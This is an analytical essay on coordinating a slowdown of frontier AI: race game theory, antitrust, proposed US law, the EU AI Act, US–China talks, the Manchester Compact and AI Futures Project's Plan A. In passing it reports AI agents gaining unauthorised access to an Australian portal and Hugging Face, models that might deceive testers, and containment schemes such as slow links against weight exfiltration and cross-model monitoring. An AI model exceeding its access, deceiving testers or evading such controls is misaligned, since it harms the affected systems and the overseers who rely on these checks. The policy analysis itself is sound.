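A small table with invented numbers can show why companies that sincerely want to slow down may still race. Companies A and B compete for a market worth 100, and each chooses either to pace, by taking the time to make every model safe, or to race. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company values its own loss from a catastrophe at 100. The probability of a catastrophe is 5 per cent if both pace, 20 per cent if one races and 25 per cent if both race. Each payoff is the company's share of the market minus its expected loss from a catastrophe.

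| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A races** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 25, B gets 25 |

If B paces, A gets 60 by racing and 45 by pacing. If B races, A gets 25 by racing and 0 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 25, when they could have had 45 each by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace doesn't change the outcome unless breaking it lowers the payoff from racing.

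The result depends on how much the companies fear a catastrophe. If each would lose 300 in one, each gets 35 when both pace, and a company that races alone gets 20, so each would rather pace as long as the other does. But if both race, each gets −25, and a company that paces while its rival races gets −40, so each would still race if it expected the other to. In this version, reassurance that the other will pace could be enough. With these probabilities, the problem is one of trust whenever each company's loss from a catastrophe would be between 200 and 600. Below 200 the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, and above 600 each would pace no matter what its rival did.

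*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The preprint models a race between two players and names four outcomes. In "Preemption" both race, in "Trust" both would like to pause but fear that the other won't, in "Safe Harmony" both pause, and in "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it.

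Altman and Brockman describe the problem as one of trust. They write that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". The companies may well fear catastrophe enough for trust to be the problem. But a company would bear only a small part of the harm to the world, and if it counts only its own losses, it will race in cases where society would want it to wait.

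Amodei has another answer, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Being careful can benefit a company overall by attracting good staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices persuaded them, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. In the table, pacing would need to bring in an extra 15 to be worthwhile against a rival that also paces, and 25 against one that races. The recruits gained might make up for the effort of an easy practice such as publishing a risk report, but they seem less likely to make up for a delay of several months.

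### Why a small group helps and where it fails

In a small group, each company relies on fewer promises. If every company has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them do is 81 per cent for two companies, 59 per cent for five and 39 per cent for nine. The chance that all of them do matters because, as Amodei argued in remarks reported by InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a single company that backs out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Companies in a small group can also monitor each other more easily, since five companies form ten pairs and nine form 36.

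The same few companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish a rival that cheats. Suppose they face the payoffs in the first table every quarter, and a company that catches the other racing will itself race from then on. The cheating company gains 15 in each quarter until its rival notices. After that, both companies get 25 instead of 45, so the cheating company loses 20 in every later quarter. If the rival notices after one quarter, cheating is worthwhile only for a company that values each quarter at less than 43 per cent of the one before. If the rival takes a year to notice, the threshold rises to 81 per cent, and many more companies would be tempted to cheat. Embedded evaluators could therefore help even without the power to stop anything, because they would shorten the time in which a company could race undetected.

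The threat of punishment can deter a developer from breaking a pledge only if the developer expects rivals to be able to retaliate later. A developer might believe that whoever first gets AI systems to build their own successors will stay ahead for good, and so have little fear of retaliation. Trump has said that "Whoever wins AI, wins", and The New Indian Express points out that, in the Leuven model, a belief like this reduces the room for agreement more than any other factor.

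The leads are also short. In the November essay, as Freedom Bunker reports, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would give up about half of it in six weeks. Anthropic's position looks more comfortable than that for now, since its shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose on the day it announced the delay. But one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react if it lost first place.

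The most obvious gap is that some rivals made no pledge. The worked example used invented yearly rates of 1 per cent for a developer outside an agreement and 0.1 per cent for one inside. For the nine developers in the earlier table, these rates give a chance of at least one catastrophic deployment over ten years of about 60 per cent with no agreement, 36 per cent if the five American companies keep one, and 9 per cent if all nine do. The 36 per cent figure is optimistic, since nothing in the White House accord guarantees that a company's risk would fall tenfold. On the other hand, the calculation treats the Chinese developers as dangerous from the first day, although they are probably some months behind. Restraint by one side alone could even raise the total risk if it let a less careful developer take the lead.

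### The limits set by competition law

American antitrust law may also stand in the way of a real agreement among companies, because it prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two rivals who agreed to delay their next models would be keeping products from customers, which the law is meant to prevent, and good intentions might not excuse them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence, holding that a court could not accept the argument that competition itself is harmful.

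Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. According to The New Indian Express, he wants an antitrust waiver so that companies can agree on limits to the rate of progress. ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, since a company can slow down on its own without a waiver but may need one to agree with rivals that all of them will slow down.

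The older proposal *Coordinated Pausing* shows how the legal risk varies with the design. It describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. In the mildest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure but without any agreement between competitors. In the second, developers jointly agree to pause under certain conditions, which seems the most exposed to an antitrust suit. In the third, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. This makes cheating harder, but the developers have still promised each other to stop. In the last, the law requires the tests and the pauses, so companies need no private agreement.

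The White House accord did not remove this obstacle because it is not a law and cannot change the antitrust statutes. A future administration, a state or a private plaintiff could still challenge what the companies agree to at their meetings. The legally safest subjects for those meetings are test methods and incident reports. A joint limit on the pace of training would do more to counter competitive pressure, but it is also the subject most likely to lead to a lawsuit.

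### Binding law in one jurisdiction

A government can order every company under its authority to do the same thing, which avoids both the prisoner's dilemma and the antitrust problem. In the payoff table, a fine of more than 25 for racing would make pacing the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. By June 2026 Amodei already thought voluntary commitments were no longer enough for some risks, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his call for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

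In November he set out five principles for a federal law. Mynavi News gives the fullest account of them.

- Developers would assess risks when they start to train a new frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before its release, and would publish serious incidents.
- A government agency, or a third party with a government licence, would test and audit models. The authorities could block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to society were unacceptable.
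- Evaluators inside each company would have access close to that of an employee.
- A model with greatly increased capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before anyone used it to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend that period.
- The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security did not match its capabilities.

According to UA.News, Amodei also considered a cap on the computing power that companies devote to advancing capabilities, but he prefers safety standards tied to capability. The waiting period is the most novel of the five ideas. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing it to "a control rod" in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. The wait would also give researchers time to study a model before it helps build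 its successor.

Federal law would reach the five American developers wherever their customers were, and it could cover internal training and testing. It would not reach a laboratory in China that did no business in the United States. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants to hold such laboratories back through measures such as a ban on sending them chips and chipmaking equipment and an end to their remote use of data centres in other countries. He may not get the federal law he wants. Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. Others in Washington want much stricter ones, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

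The states have acted first, though less ambitiously. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Business Standard notes that neither limits how fast models can improve themselves. Their main requirements apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. Revenue is an imperfect measure of danger, because a well-funded laboratory with no products could train a frontier model and stay below the threshold. Companies can also comply only on paper. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as the one it takes seriously, and expects that a developer could game the risk reports Amodei wants in much the same way.

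The European Union has the strongest sanction in force. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, test their models against attack, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computation), a limit known as a compute threshold. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

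The Act applies to anyone who offers a model on the European market, so a Chinese developer with European customers has the same duties as an American one. This gives it a wider reach than any set of company pledges so far. But a developer who can do without European customers can ignore the Commission. The rules may also not cover models that a company uses only for its own research, which is where Amodei expects the most dangerous acceleration. If a developer has published a model's parameters, a recall does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

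### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the former Trump official who warned that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, also doubts the companies' motives. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that suited it, according to UA.News. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them against its competitors. On the night of Amodei's September essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

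The suspicion has some basis. The economist George Stigler argued decades ago that industries usually acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules only companies with large legal teams can follow would let the leaders shut out start-ups, Freedom Bunker reports. He adds that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators honest. Anthropic also hurt its own case in October, when a draft bill it had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of its lobbyists then promised to revise the text, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws, according to UA.News.

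Anthropic's defenders can point out that small companies are mostly exempt. Amodei says Anthropic has tried to spare firms unlikely to produce frontier models, citing the revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Start-ups answer that they still bear higher costs, and Lawfare suggests judging such laws by what small developers experience. The November essay also contains terms that a company seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they have followed every rule.

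The economist Alex Tabarrok (not Maxwell Tabarrok, who criticised Bostrom) replies more generally, in remarks reported by UA.News, that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate about AI is taking place in public, before voters who distrust the industry. His argument is persuasive about the passing of a law, but less so about the years afterwards, when agencies set the thresholds and grant the licences with far fewer people watching.

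Anthropic also did part of what Sacks had dared it to do. It delayed its next model and accepted a waiting period before any law required either. OpenAI paused some of its work. These steps were short, and nobody outside the companies has measured what the companies lost by taking them. Still, a company interested only in burdening its rivals would have had no reason to take them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning that commercial competition can make the risks worse, and is willing to assume that he is sincere. But Karpf argues that Amodei should not set the pace of the race, because his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is an argument against relying on company pledges, and it tends to support the kind of public authority that Amodei says he wants. It also gives legislators a reason to write the standards themselves.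 If they copied Anthropic's existing practices into law, the rules would cost Anthropic almost nothing, burden other developers, and spread any mistake in those practices to every developer the law covered.

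## The US–China dialogue and calls for a global pact

Even a strict American law would leave developers in China free to continue, so a slowdown in both countries would require an agreement between their governments. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to exchange views about AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on training. The United Nations and the British government were pursuing a wider agreement, despite objections from the US government.

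### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

In May 2026 Beijing confirmed that China and the United States would hold formal talks on governing AI. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), both worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. Misuse is an easier subject for talks than misalignment, because neither government wants to protect terrorists, while preventing misaligned AI would require each to restrain its own companies.

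In September President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington. The White House described the results in a fact sheet, and the Chinese State Council published its own text a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House said the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The State Council's wording is almost identical but uses "AI" wherever the American text uses "SI". The bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), also uses "AI".

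"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". This difference is harmless in an agreement to talk. But an agreement to restrict training would have to specify which systems it covered, and researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly than Trump does.

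Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese laboratory found that a new model was deceiving its testers and locked it down before it did any harm, American developers using similar methods would want to know, but perhaps nobody would have to tell them. The channel also links only two governments. ChinaTechNews reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June. Neither text would have obliged Washington to warn Australia.

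Berkowitz mentions that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963 made each side less likely to misread the other, though it didn't limit weapons. An AI channel could do the same if an American company's runaway agents broke into a Chinese ministry and Beijing mistook it for an attack. Less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, so a modest step can come shortly before a real limit. But those governments had been negotiating over tests for years, while Washington and Beijing have announced no negotiation over AI training.

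A hotline also works only if someone answers it. The two governments agreed at the same time to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), but their existing military contacts have failed before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI dialogue was also part of a package with tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, so a trade dispute could interrupt it.

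### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the incident channel in talks with Chinese officials before Xi's visit. In a New York speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned his audience to have no illusions about how much the two countries differed.

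Exchanging test methods would do more than a hotline to prevent misalignment. A laboratory could adopt a better test immediately, without a treaty, and sharing a test that catches deception would give a rival little help in building a stronger model. But no developer would have to use the tests or act on the results. Bessent also spoke only of testing before release, but the models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during OpenAI's internal tests.

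Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent afterwards told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The White House had put a similar understanding in writing in November 2024, when it reported that Xi and President Biden had met and both affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

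The Shenzhen understanding sounds broader, but it is hard to hold either government to it because neither has published the wording. A human could be "involved" by approving every strike, or by approving an operation and letting a system choose the targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Even a precise rule would cover only how armies use AI, so a company could train and run a misaligned model in its own data centre without breaking the rule.

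Neither government accepted a limit on training in any of these texts and announcements. They also did not agree on any way to verify that the other side was keeping its commitments, or on any penalty for breaking them.

### Why neither government will slow down

Trump's main argument is rivalry with China. He had asked American companies not to slow down so that the country could keep its dominance (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). ChinaTechNews reports that he called fears for human survival a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Bessent had said in June that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Before Xi's visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Khaleej Times, 2026, *US, China to set up 'communication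 channel' for AI incidents*).

In Shenzhen Trump gave a second reason, saying the United States would not permit rules that "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", though he also said "we have to watch it".

ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese leaders and state-backed media responded to Amodei's September essay by calling his warnings "fearmongering" intended to give the United States the advantage. Amodei had given them some grounds for suspicion. He asked for cooperation with China, but also argued that democracies should prevent it from becoming the dominant AI power, and he wants to cut its laboratories off from advanced chips. Xi has been milder. He said at the White House that AI must always remain "under human control", and told Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". He did not propose slowing AI development in either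 remark.

Each side has suspected that a slowdown would favour the other, but they probably have different slowdowns in mind. American officials picture a halt that Chinese laboratories ignore, and Chinese officials picture one that freezes them in second place. Good verification would largely answer the American worry. Answering the Chinese one would require terms that let China narrow the gap or share in the benefits, and Bessent has shown little interest in those. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that in May he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead, and said the United States would put its own practices and values into the safeguards and then "roll those out to the world".

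Trump's objection that rules would destroy AI's potential does not depend on China, so it would remain even if each government could see everything the other did.

### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

Other governments have asked for much more. Shortly before the UN General Assembly in September, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. The United States and China did not endorse the call, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). The governments most willing to accept binding rules were therefore mostly those without a leading AI developer.

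Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. The Council is the one existing body that could legally bind every state without asking each of them to sign. Its Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, requires all states to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. Such a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, who include the United States and China. The Council could therefore extend a restriction that both powers already accepted to all 193 UN members, but it could not impose one on either of them.

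The UN's AI bodies have no such powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others discuss it. The resolution asks the panel for findings that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel might still help with one cause of racing, the disagreement among developers and governments about how large the danger is.

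UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards. He cited its alliance with the United States and its ties with the European Union, which may impress Beijing less than they do Washington. On 30 November he gave the idea a name, the "Manchester Compact", and promised to pursue it while Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

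- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first of these is closer to a rule against misaligned AI than anything the United States and China have agreed. Its practical effect depends on how much a developer has to prove. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, advised Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the Compact required proof, developers could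 not provide it for those systems, and the guardrail would amount to a halt. If it required only reasonable efforts, most developers would say they already comply. The institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and their wording may largely settle how much developers must prove.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Burnham on 1 December, reposting his remarks on X and calling AI regulation and governance very important, according to Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026). Amodei also welcomed the plan, saying that no company or country could do this alone, as Omni's *Burnham manar till global uppslutning mot AI-hot* reported. Support from the heads of two leading laboratories makes it harder to dismiss the plan as technically uninformed, but neither man committed his company to anything new.

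The US government is a bigger obstacle than the companies. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports, and Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. G20 leaders normally act by consensus, so one determined member can block or weaken a declaration, and their declarations are not legally binding. The timetable is also slow. Burnham wants work to begin at once, but the Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Amodei feared that a group of misaligned agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, a period that will have ended by mid-September 2027.

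### What each track would have to add

| | US–China dialogue | UN bodies | Proposed Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Two states, home to all nine developers in the earlier table | 193 states; 15 on the Security Council | G20 members, including the United States and China, if they accept |
| Obligations | Exchange views; set up an incident channel | No limits on AI development | Four guardrails, with standards still to come |
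| Checking | None | The panel reviews research and does not inspect laboratories | Independent experts, whose powers nobody has settled |
| Enforcement | None | None on AI; the Security Council could act, subject to a veto | None proposed |

The US–China dialogue includes the right countries for now. To prevent the deployment of a misaligned system, the two governments would have to agree on what a developer must demonstrate before running a powerful model, even internally, and on stopping any model that fails. Each would need to see enough of the other's large data centres to detect a secret training run and respond before the other country gained a decisive lead. Each would also need power over its own companies. The White House accord is voluntary, so a president who promised Xi that American laboratories would stop would probably need a new law to keep that promise. Several proposed US–China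 treaties contain terms intended to meet these requirements.

The Manchester Compact would need the same terms, but Washington and Beijing would first have to consent to it. It would also need inspectors whom both governments trusted. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, but a Chinese developer might well refuse to open its models to an institute run by America's closest ally. A mixed international team would be easier to accept, though each government would still worry about inspectors taking secrets home.

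The other G20 members do have bargaining power. Companies in the European Union, Japan and South Korea make much of the equipment and memory that advanced AI chips require, so their governments could make supply conditional on accepting inspections. Imposing that condition on the United States would be a far bigger step than signing a statement of principles, because most of those governments rely on the United States for defence.

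## Plan A: a verified slowdown between the United States and China

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed of these proposals in July 2026. The non-profit research group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, was already known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a race between AI companies ends in either human extinction or lasting rule by a few people. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the new proposal's premise is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready for it.

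AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the proposal, called Plan A, as a story that runs to 2040. Without a deal, the companies in the story would have built superintelligence in 2030. *AI 2040* recommends the plan but doesn't predict that anyone will adopt it. The project chose a story because it thinks many policies sound good only until someone tries to write a plausible account of their success. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that in the story the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so.

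### From a halt in 2029 to a restart in 2040

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese summary, gives the dates.

| Period | Stage of the plan |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China stop training new models; people keep using the existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most countries join a consortium that manages AI development |
| 2030–2035 | Training resumes, and capability may rise as far as the level of top human experts |
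| 2035–2039 | Capability stays at that level while researchers work on alignment |
| From 2040 | Limits loosen once researchers have confirmed that this is safe, and superintelligence follows |

Plan A sets the 2035 ceiling at a level where AI systems could do much useful research but safeguards could still contain them. Alexander explains that such systems might be similar enough to today's for present alignment methods to mostly work. If those methods fail, the plan relies on keeping the systems inside secure data centres, with outside connections so slow that a model would need decades to send out its weights. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch each model and report anything suspicious to human monitors. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the governments do not allow one yet.

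Inside those data centres, billions of AI workers would spend years on alignment. But these systems might themselves be misaligned, and a misaligned system could produce research that looked sound and was not. Alexander answers that the first task would be to get the systems to do honest alignment research. That order is sensible, though it still requires people to recognise subtly bad research.

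Around 2040, governments would give the final say over a few powers, such as nuclear weapons, to AI systems they were certain were aligned. Presidents and party leaders would still set policy, but an AI could refuse a launch order given during a coup. The intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards, which Alexander says is only for the sake of the story. He thinks people should wait until 2100 if the systems advise it.

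### Counting the chips

The agreement has to work even if each government expects the other to cheat. It starts with new AI chips, which only a few companies design, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories make. The two governments would tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and would send inspectors to make sure they did. This may not be as easy as Alexander says, because TSMC, one of the main manufacturers, is in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. Taiwan's government would have to let Chinese inspectors in.

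Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. Inspectors would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of all chips this way. Kokotajlo said in a podcast interview recorded in late July that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute was in large data centres that governments could declare (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

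The owners would then move their chips to licensed sites, which Alexander calls "whitesites", where auditors from the other country could check what the chips were doing. The chips would still run AI models for users, so the auditors would have to tell that apart from training. When a company trains a large model, thousands of machines exchange updates every few seconds over a fast internal network. Running a finished model takes much less communication. The plan would therefore remove the fast network at sites that only run models and limit traffic on the slower network.

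This would help because one update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take a machine about 28 hours to send at 10 million bytes a second. Cheaters could use training methods that need fewer exchanges, but nobody has shown that these work at frontier scale.

The auditors would also record traffic and recompute a random sample of it to confirm that approved models had produced it. If they recomputed one operation in every thousand, an operator who ran 5,000 forbidden operations would have a less than 1 per cent chance (0.999^5000) of escaping detection.

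Alexander thinks this technology would take one or two years to get ready. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, another account of the July interview, puts the cost of the initial hardware at less than 10 billion dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, gives the timing some independent support. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it concluded that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, though some agreements would need major investment in new equipment.

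Inspectors could ignore phones and home computers, so the plan would not need the universal surveillance of Bostrom's Panopticon. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's supply. Even the Chinese government could not enlist that many in secret.

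### What a hidden project could do

The plan assumes that each government hides as many chips as it can and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The AI Futures Project calculates that a government that hid 1.5 per cent of its compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

The reasoning is that progress depends mainly on compute, and a hidden project would have very little. The scenario assumes that the world has the equivalent of about 200 million Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2029, with about half of them used for AI research and development. The secret project in the story has about 500,000, or one two-hundredth of the compute used for open research. With the same methods, it would need 200 years to match one year of open research.

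But methods improve, and a hidden project can copy them. The table below assumes, for illustration, that one year of the open projects' compute in 2029 would be enough to build a superintelligence, and that the hidden chips run continuously. It shows how long a hidden project would take if better methods reduced the compute needed. The second row is for 3 million chips, or 1.5 per cent of the world total.

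| Hidden chips | Methods never improve | Compute needed halves every two years | Compute needed halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 200 years | 12 years | 7 years |
| 3 million | 33 years | 7 years | 5 years |

Only the smaller project takes more than a decade, and only if methods improve at the slower rate. There is some reason to expect a small project. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. If that share still held in 2029, China would have about 10 million of the 200 million chips, and hiding 1.5 per cent of them would give it only 150,000.

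Progress in AI methods is harder to control. The plan tries to slow it and to let capability rise mainly through more chips at audited sites, since chips cannot leak as ideas can. A critic replying to AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan doubted that this would be enough, because he expected researchers to find and publish a learning method so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. He wanted governments to restrict the most advanced knowledge to people with security clearance, as they do for nuclear weapons.

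The team replied that limiting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was, but was open to stricter rules given enough political will. Another commenter argued that secrecy could also undermine verification. If only Washington and Beijing knew of an extremely efficient method, each could run it without the other noticing, so the agreement could no longer be verified just when both had the most to gain by cheating.

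Alexander accepts that this limits how long the agreement can last. Once a university-grade computer can train a dangerous system, he writes, anyone might be hiding a few of these computers, and an agreement that does not depend on trust becomes impossible. He thinks some cheap measures could delay that point, but preventing it altogether might take authoritarian controls or slower economic growth.

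### Open research

The plan's most unusual demand is "total research transparency". According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of frontier models, this roughly means that anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run any experiment a researcher can run. Model weights would stay secret even from researchers, and customers' data would stay private. If one government disliked something a company was doing, the two governments could discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

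The blog argues that this would make rules much easier to write and enforce, and describes how METR worked on a recent report about the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance by showing how it related to misalignment, so it could not ask open questions, such as how a company trained its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss the information. A friend of the blog's author compared the work to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking whether the owners knew of any unlocked doors.

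If research were open, outsiders could notice violations without knowing in advance what to look for. Researchers at competing companies would be good at spotting them and would have a strong incentive to report them. Rules could be less precise, because outsiders could see when a company ignored the spirit of a rule. Openness would also make it harder for a company to build a hidden loyalty to itself into a system that governments relied on.

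The same author calls this "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The author thinks a more limited system of outside auditors is more likely. That seems right, since companies have been reluctant to give even evaluators full access, as the dispute over embedded evaluators showed. But weaker transparency would affect auditing as well as safety research. Auditors who recompute a company's work may see its secrets, and companies would resist that much less if the research was already public.

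### Why the plan spreads capability

Plan A would help more companies build powerful AI, and AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies in several countries to catch up with the leaders. The plan is designed this way because the group fears concentrated power nearly as much as misalignment. It argues that even if the winner of a race aligned its systems, a tiny group or a single person might control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months, long enough to take over. An agreement that left one leading company in each country would still leave that danger in both countries.

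Spreading capability also supports the agreement. A company without a lead has less to gain by racing secretly, and models from rival companies can monitor one another. China would have less reason to suspect that a slowdown was meant to keep it in second place.

The plan combines this with a small number of decision-makers by having companies build the models while the two governments decide how capable they can be. Alexander describes a ceiling on capability that Washington and Beijing raise together at the same rate, with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek all training below it in monitored sites. Knowledge would spread and people everywhere could use the results, but the chips needed for a frontier model would remain where both governments can see them.

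Having more developers still raises the chance of an accident. In the worked example with invented numbers, six developers with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent each had a combined risk of about 6 per cent over ten years. With 36 developers, each one's yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.017 per cent to keep the total the same. Plan A relies on the ceiling, the open research and the secure sites to make each developer that much safer. The combined risk would rise less with more developers if those who share all their research also make the same mistakes, though then a single mistake could affect all of them.

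The spread of knowledge is also hard to undo. If the agreement collapsed after ten years, dozens of companies would know how to build what only a few could have built at the start.

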